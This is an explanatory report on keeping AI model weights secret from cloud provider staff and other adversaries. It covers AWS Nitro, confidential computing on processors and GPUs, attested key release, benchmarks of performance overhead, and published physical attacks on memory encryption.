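Weights are most exposed to the provider's staff in the memory of a running machine, where network rules, permissions and keys no longer protect them. Two kinds of hardware are meant to protect them there. AWS builds servers that it says none of its employees can log in to, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sell chips that can keep a customer's data from whoever operates the server. A developer who relies on AWS's servers still has to trust AWS, while one who relies on the chips has to trust their makers and whoever decides which machines receive the decryption keys.

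### How the Nitro System removes the administrator's login

On older cloud servers, a privileged operating system ran on the same processors as the customers' virtual machines. It moved their data to and from disks and the network, and the provider's administrators could log in to it to repair faults. Anyone with full rights on that system could read the virtual machines' memory.

AWS launched the Nitro System in 2017 and has used it for every type of virtual machine introduced since the start of 2018. AWS (2024) describes three main parts. The Nitro Cards are separate devices that control the server and handle its storage and networking, independently of the main board where customers' programs run. A security chip checks the server's firmware at startup and protects it from unauthorised changes. A deliberately small hypervisor runs on the main processors and keeps customers' machines apart.

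The cards do the work that once needed a full operating system, so administrators have nothing to log in to. AWS employees manage a server by sending it commands from a fixed set, none of which lets them run a program of their choice. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro components never open outgoing connections in normal operation. They wait for a command, check it, carry it out and return the result.

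AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* states that neither AWS staff nor AWS systems can log in to these servers, read a customer's memory or read data on encrypted disks. A statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024) extends this claim to data that customers send to accelerators, including NVIDIA GPUs and AWS's Trainium and Inferentia chips. If this is true, AWS's remote staff cannot read a running model, and the developer gets this protection without changing any settings.

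AWS has also written the restriction into its service terms, and AWS (2026) calls it "legally binding, not just technical documentation". The contract gives AWS a reason to keep its promise and lets the developer claim damages if it doesn't. But the developer would first have to discover the breach, and damages would not recover the weights.

### What NCC Group reviewed

In late 2022, AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review its claims about Nitro. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven of these claims in *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad*, the Spanish edition of the resulting report. The seven included the claims that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach a customer's content, and that hosts run only signed software, which no employee can install directly.

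The consultants interviewed Nitro's engineers and read internal design documents, which AWS let them see only on its own system. They found no gap in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims. They also described what a malicious operator could do with the commands he is allowed to send. His access token would soon expire, and quotas would limit how many machines he could affect. The damage would resemble a small hardware failure, so he could interrupt a running model but not copy it.

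NCC Group did no hands-on testing, and its review excluded the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, the wider control plane for virtual machines, and physical security. Redford and Kuan wrote that they could not vouch for the accuracy of what AWS had told them or confirm that the finished system matched its design. The review is therefore good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to give its staff no means of access, but weak evidence that the hypervisor and firmware are free of faults that would allow it.

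NCC Group concluded that the Nitro System's design supported AWS's security claims, but others have described the review more generously. AWS wrote in its 2026 slides that NCC Group "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", and Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in their 2025 design paper that a third party had verified the restriction on operators.

AWS has since added the Nitro Isolation Engine, software that separates customers' machines. The company has set out to prove mathematically that this software is correct, and it published a technical paper on the engine in 2026. Such a proof can rule out many programming mistakes in the code it covers, but it can't show a customer that a particular server is running that code.

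### Trust in AWS's updates

AWS writes and signs the hypervisor and firmware and sends out the updates. Redford and Kuan concluded that its procedures would prevent a malicious operator, or even one of Nitro's own developers, from adding unauthorised functions. But the company's leadership controls those procedures. If executives chose, or a government compelled them, to release a version of the hypervisor that copied customers' memory, the hosts would presumably accept it as genuine. No customer setting would prevent this. Nitro therefore protects against a dishonest engineer much better than it protects against Habryka's scenario, in which an executive backs the theft.

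Customers can check some of the software their own machines have started. AWS offers attestation, a signed statement of which software a machine is running, through a component called NitroTPM and specially prepared machine images. A developer can build an image that its own engineers cannot log in to, then have the key service release keys only to machines running that image. This helps restrain the developer's own administrators, but the developer must still trust AWS about what the machine is running, because AWS's system produces the signature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that someone who exploited a flaw in the hypervisor or stole its signing key could forge a signature.

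### Trusted execution environments in processors and GPUs

A developer who uses a chip maker's trusted execution environment (TEE) relies on a company that usually does not operate the data centre. Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never has. It also disables the debugging features that an administrator could otherwise use to inspect a running program.

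When the processor starts a piece of software, it measures it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software is altered. It signs these measurements with a key that can be traced to the chip maker. A remote computer can then check that a machine is a genuine TEE running the expected program before sending it anything secret.

Weights also have to reach the accelerator, which is a separate device. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode in which they sign their own attestation and exchange encrypted data with the processor's TEE. If an accelerator lacks this mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching it exclusively to the protected virtual machine. They warn that this is "not airtight", because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted.

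### How a protected machine receives a checkpoint

The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic presents a reference design and does not describe how Anthropic hosts Claude. The earlier example of a 2-terabyte checkpoint in 1,000 shards can illustrate the design.

The developer first builds the program that will load and run the model, and records the program's measurement. The program must not contain secrets, because people outside the TEE can read its files. Since it will handle the unencrypted weights, the developer has to trust the people who write it, every library it includes and the machine that compiles it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source code and compare the results. If a build machine has added code, the results will differ.

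The developer then encrypts the shards with envelope encryption and uploads them. The storage service and its staff hold only encrypted files. But the training cluster and its administrators remain in the trusted base, because the finished weights existed there unencrypted. The paper suggests destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready or, for the most dangerous models, training inside a TEE as well.

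When the developer needs a server, the provider's software starts the protected machine and passes it the encrypted shards. The provider could turn the machine off or refuse to start it. But the machine is designed to keep the weights secret even if an attacker controls everything on the host outside the TEE, so the developer doesn't need to trust the host's software with them.

The protected machine next creates a temporary key pair for its attestation, and the processor signs a report containing the machine's measurements and the public key. The GPU needs a separate attestation, which *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes for NVIDIA's Hopper chips. The checking program sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns it in a signed report, so that an attacker can't reuse an old report. The program checks with one NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been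 revoked, gets the expected firmware measurements from another, and compares them with the report. The developer therefore has to trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD to have designed the chips correctly, kept their signing keys secret and published the right reference values.

The protected machine sends the evidence to a key service, which checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. If they match, the service unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key, so that only that machine can decrypt it. The developer has to trust whoever operates this check and whoever can edit the list, because either could approve a program that leaks the weights.

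The machine uses the data keys to decrypt the shards inside the processor's protected memory. It then encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them and keeps them in its own memory while the model runs. In another version of the design, only the GPU can get the data keys, and the processor forwards the encrypted shards. Programs on the processor then never have access to the unencrypted weights, so they don't need a TEE.

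### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three options for the key service. The most convenient is the provider's own service, such as AWS KMS, which can already check some kinds of attestation. But an attacker with the developer's administrator account could edit the key policy, and the provider could bypass it.

The developer can instead run a key service on its own equipment or at a different cloud. Then neither the hosting provider nor someone with access to the developer's account at that provider could change the rule for releasing keys. This is difficult to engineer, because the developer's software must protect the keys and check the attestation correctly. A mistake in the check might let a malicious machine pass as an approved one.

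The strictest arrangement runs the key service inside a TEE, where it generates the key, and the key never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this. Some current TEEs make this arrangement awkward because they have no permanent storage, so the key service would have to run continuously to keep the key in its encrypted memory.

The developer also needs to remove flawed versions of its loading program from the approved list. If an old version stays on the list after a corrected one is released, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and receive the keys. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service disconnected except while a machine is loading weights. This would suit a model that a few servers load once a week better than a public service that starts new machines every hour.

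### Administrators who can enter a protected machine

Clouds often run large services with Kubernetes, software that starts programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to open a session with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor's memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the session runs inside the virtual machine. If the provider operates Kubernetes for the customer, this command may give its staff back the access that the hardware took away.

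The EnclaveX system releases keys only to the program that needs them, after checking that program separately from the rest of the machine. It also disables the features that let an administrator copy the program's memory. A simpler precaution is to remove the administrator's command and every other kind of login from the approved image. The developer would then have to replace a faulty machine instead of repairing it.

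### What a developer can rent

All three large clouds rent virtual machines with some form of TEE on the processor. AWS offers AMD's SEV-SNP on some machine types, and says it always encrypts memory on its recent processors. Encryption alone makes it harder to steal data by removing memory modules, but does not necessarily keep out the hypervisor. With SEV-SNP, each virtual machine has its own encryption key.

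Protected accelerators are scarcer. By 2025, Azure and Google Cloud both offered confidential machines with a single NVIDIA H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. Its 80 or 94 gigabytes of memory are enough for a small model, but a trillion-parameter model needs 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, can protect eight GPUs and the links between them within one server. In the best published test of such a server, the researchers configured the host themselves, so the test shows what the hardware can do but not what any of the three clouds rents.

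Before relying on a multi-GPU machine, a developer should confirm that the confidential mode covers every GPU in it. The developer should also find out whether they can get the signed reports from the processor and GPUs and check them themselves. If the provider shares only its own verdict on those reports, the developer has to trust the provider to be honest about the result.

Amazon's Trainium relies on the Nitro System. AWS says its employees cannot reach data sent to the chip, but this claim concerns the server around the chip and does not mean that the chip can prove its own state to the customer. Google has extended confidential computing to its TPUs for at least one of its own services, Private AI Compute, which it announced in November 2025 for running its Gemini models. Outside developers cannot use that service to load their own weights onto a protected TPU.

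*CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) observes that a single machine without a TEE, or an accelerator of a different kind, breaks the chain of protection. This matters to Anthropic, which runs Claude on TPUs and Trainium as well as NVIDIA GPUs. Protecting only the NVIDIA machines would leave the weights exposed wherever the other chips were less secure.

### How much speed the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a server with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with the same disks and model files, changing only whether the protection was on. The inference figures below show the loss in output, and the training figures show the extra time per step.

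| Workload | GPUs | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B inference, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B inference, modified software | 1 | About 1%, with a worst case of 6.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 inference, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 inference, 256-token answers | 8 | 14% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |
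| Training a 41-billion-parameter dense model at 16 bits | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same dense model at 8 bits | 8 | 24% |

The protection barely slows the GPUs' arithmetic, but it adds a delay when data or instructions cross an encrypted link. Each instruction from the processor to a GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of generating text, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5 milliseconds. Software that records a whole step and sends it as a single instruction avoids most of this delay.

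Standard software also loses time because the protection makes the GPU wait while each new token is copied back to the processor. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so that the GPU could continue. When they wrote, the common serving frameworks did not yet include this change, so a developer who turned on the protection without it might conclude that the protection reduces capacity by a third.

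The slowdown from encryption between GPUs is harder to avoid, because encryption lowers the speed of those links by 10 to 18 per cent. The developer can reduce the effect by arranging the model so that the GPUs exchange less data. Running MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, on four GPUs instead of eight halved the performance overhead of protection and kept 94 per cent of the output.

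Loading a model also takes longer. At its slowest, the protected link to each GPU carried 3.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 51.6 without protection. If eight GPUs loaded a 500-gigabyte model in parallel at that speed, they would need about 18 seconds instead of just over one. The delay is minor if the server has already spent seven minutes downloading the files.

Overheads measured on Hopper chips look much worse. Schambach and colleagues found 35 to 63 per cent when running a small Llama model on one H200. Asad and Grunseid's results with unmodified software fall partly in the same range, which suggests that software explains much of the difference between the two studies. Neither team tested the other's set-up, however. Jain and colleagues cited added delays of 10 to 20 per cent as a reason most inference runs without this protection. That reason is weaker on Blackwell, at least for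 services that write long answers.

The Blackwell results come from one server, and many are from single runs and could be off by about two percentage points. The researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably gains if more customers adopt the technology. They assumed the technology is secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

Training costs deserve more caution. If a $200 million training run took 13 per cent longer on rented machines, the extra rent would be about $26 million. The study also measured only one server, while large runs use thousands of GPUs across many.

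### Links between servers

A server with eight B200 GPUs has about 1.5 terabytes of usable GPU memory. The trillion-parameter model fits if the developer rounds its weights to eight or four bits, but at 16 bits per weight it needs a second server. Training a model of that size takes many more servers, which constantly exchange the weights or data derived from them.

Clusters normally let network cards read and write GPU memory directly, a method called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks it. Data going to another server must instead pass through the processors at both ends, over the slower encrypted link. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay, but for a large training run it could be much greater than 13 per cent.

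A developer could turn off confidential mode for training and keep the fast network, but the weights would then cross the provider's cables and switches without the hardware's protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training and the security of links between accelerators out of their design. The TDISP standard is meant to put GPUs and network cards inside the same protected boundary, which would restore the direct route. The server that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

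A developer may therefore be able to keep the provider's staff from accessing a finished model while it serves the public, but still have to trust them during the months of training.

### Leaks through the developer's own software

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that its confidential machines do not protect against. These include a malicious machine image from the model's owner, flaws in the inference software, an application that logs private data, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, physical attacks, and side channels, which reveal secrets through effects such as timing.

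Flaws in the inference software may be the most common of these problems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a minimal program inside the TEE, but serving a large model usually requires a GPU driver, a machine-learning library such as PyTorch and a lot of other code. A user who found a flaw in how this software handles requests might be able to run a program inside the protected machine. That program could read the weights just as the legitimate software does.

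The attacker would still have to get the weights out, so the earlier controls on outgoing traffic remain necessary. The TEE could also make the theft harder to notice, because the host's monitoring tools can't inspect what runs inside it. The developer therefore has to build monitoring into the approved image and keep weights out of the logs.

NVIDIA's division of roles helps protect against dishonest administrators. By default, whoever controls the release of keys has no administrative rights over the hosts or virtual machines, and the platform's operator has no access to the keys, so one corrupt person in the operator's role can't both start a machine and approve it. The person who controls key release is more dangerous, but the developer can require a second employee to approve each change to the list.

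### Physical attacks on memory encryption

In October 2025, academic researchers published two attacks that place a small device between a processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM defeated protections from Intel and AMD on an older type of memory, using a device that cost about $50. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. Both attacks need physical access to the server.

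They exploit a compromise that keeps memory fast, in which the processors always encrypt the same value at the same address in the same way. TEE.fail recorded encrypted data on its way to and from memory and used the repeated patterns to work out secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. In Battering RAM, the device quietly redirected some memory addresses, so the processor read or wrote encrypted data in the wrong place.

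A thief gains more from a stolen attestation key than from the slow memory reading that yields it. The thief could run the developer's program on an unprotected machine, forge a report that the machine was protected, and receive the real data keys. With those keys and the encrypted shards, the thief would have usable weights. TEE.fail showed that forged processor reports could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection.

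The compromised processor can be outside the building where the model runs. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a thief could buy one and extract its key in a private laboratory. The developer can make this harder by accepting only identified machines at its provider and only requests from its own network segment. An employee in the data centre might get around both rules by attacking one of the accepted machines.

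Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop attacks of this kind, and NVIDIA's list also excludes physical attacks in general. This fairly describes what the companies promise, but it leaves the developer relying on the provider's guards, cameras and staff checks. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* says AWS strictly controls entry to its data centres, but NCC Group's review excluded those controls, and a developer has little means of checking them.

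The weights may also be exposed in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted throughout, including in GPU memory, but they measured the overhead of encryption only on paths into or out of a GPU. Jain and colleagues say that the GPU restricts which programs can read its memory but stores the weights there unencrypted. If so, someone who could probe the memory inside the chip's package could read them, though that would probably take far more skill than fitting a device to an ordinary memory socket.

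Jain and colleagues propose a system, CloakLM, to make such a copy less useful. It scatters and shuffles the weights across GPU memory, so a raw copy no longer shows where each layer begins. It also restricts traffic on the link to the processor, leaving a thief less capacity for copying. CloakLM needs no special hardware, and the researchers report nearly normal speed with Llama and Qwen models. They say it makes theft harder but does not make the weights secret, and that an attacker who controls the host's operating system can defeat it. The scrambled copy still contains every weight, so a well-funded thief might be able to put them back in order.

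### Which adversaries remain

The table shows whether each kind of hardware protects the weights from each of the six adversaries described at the start. The entries for the chip makers' TEEs cover the case where the developer runs its own key service and uploads only encrypted weights.

| Adversary | AWS Nitro | Attested processor and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with stolen customer credentials | Remains | Can copy encrypted files, but gets no keys without an approved machine |
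| Developer's own administrator | Remains, unless the developer locks its machine images and key policy | Remains if he can change the approved software or the release rule |
| Another tenant | Shut out unless the hypervisor has a flaw | Shut out even if he takes over the host, barring a flaw in the TEE |
| Provider staff working remotely | Shut out if AWS built the system as designed | Shut out, barring a flaw in the TEE |
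| Provider staff with physical access | Largely untested | Remain, but need special equipment |
| State | Could put pressure on AWS | Could put pressure on a chip maker or use a technician |

Attested machines most clearly improve protection against a remote employee of the provider who can run code on the host. If the developer uses such a machine and keeps the keys elsewhere, that employee would obtain only encrypted memory. The same setup protects against another tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine and takes over the host.

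The developer also takes on new risks. It must now trust NVIDIA and either Intel or AMD, and a flaw in one of their designs could expose models at several clouds. The few employees who maintain the list of approved software become obvious targets for bribery. A technician at the provider remains a threat, but would have to attach a device to a live server unnoticed, whereas previously an engineer could have copied the weights remotely.
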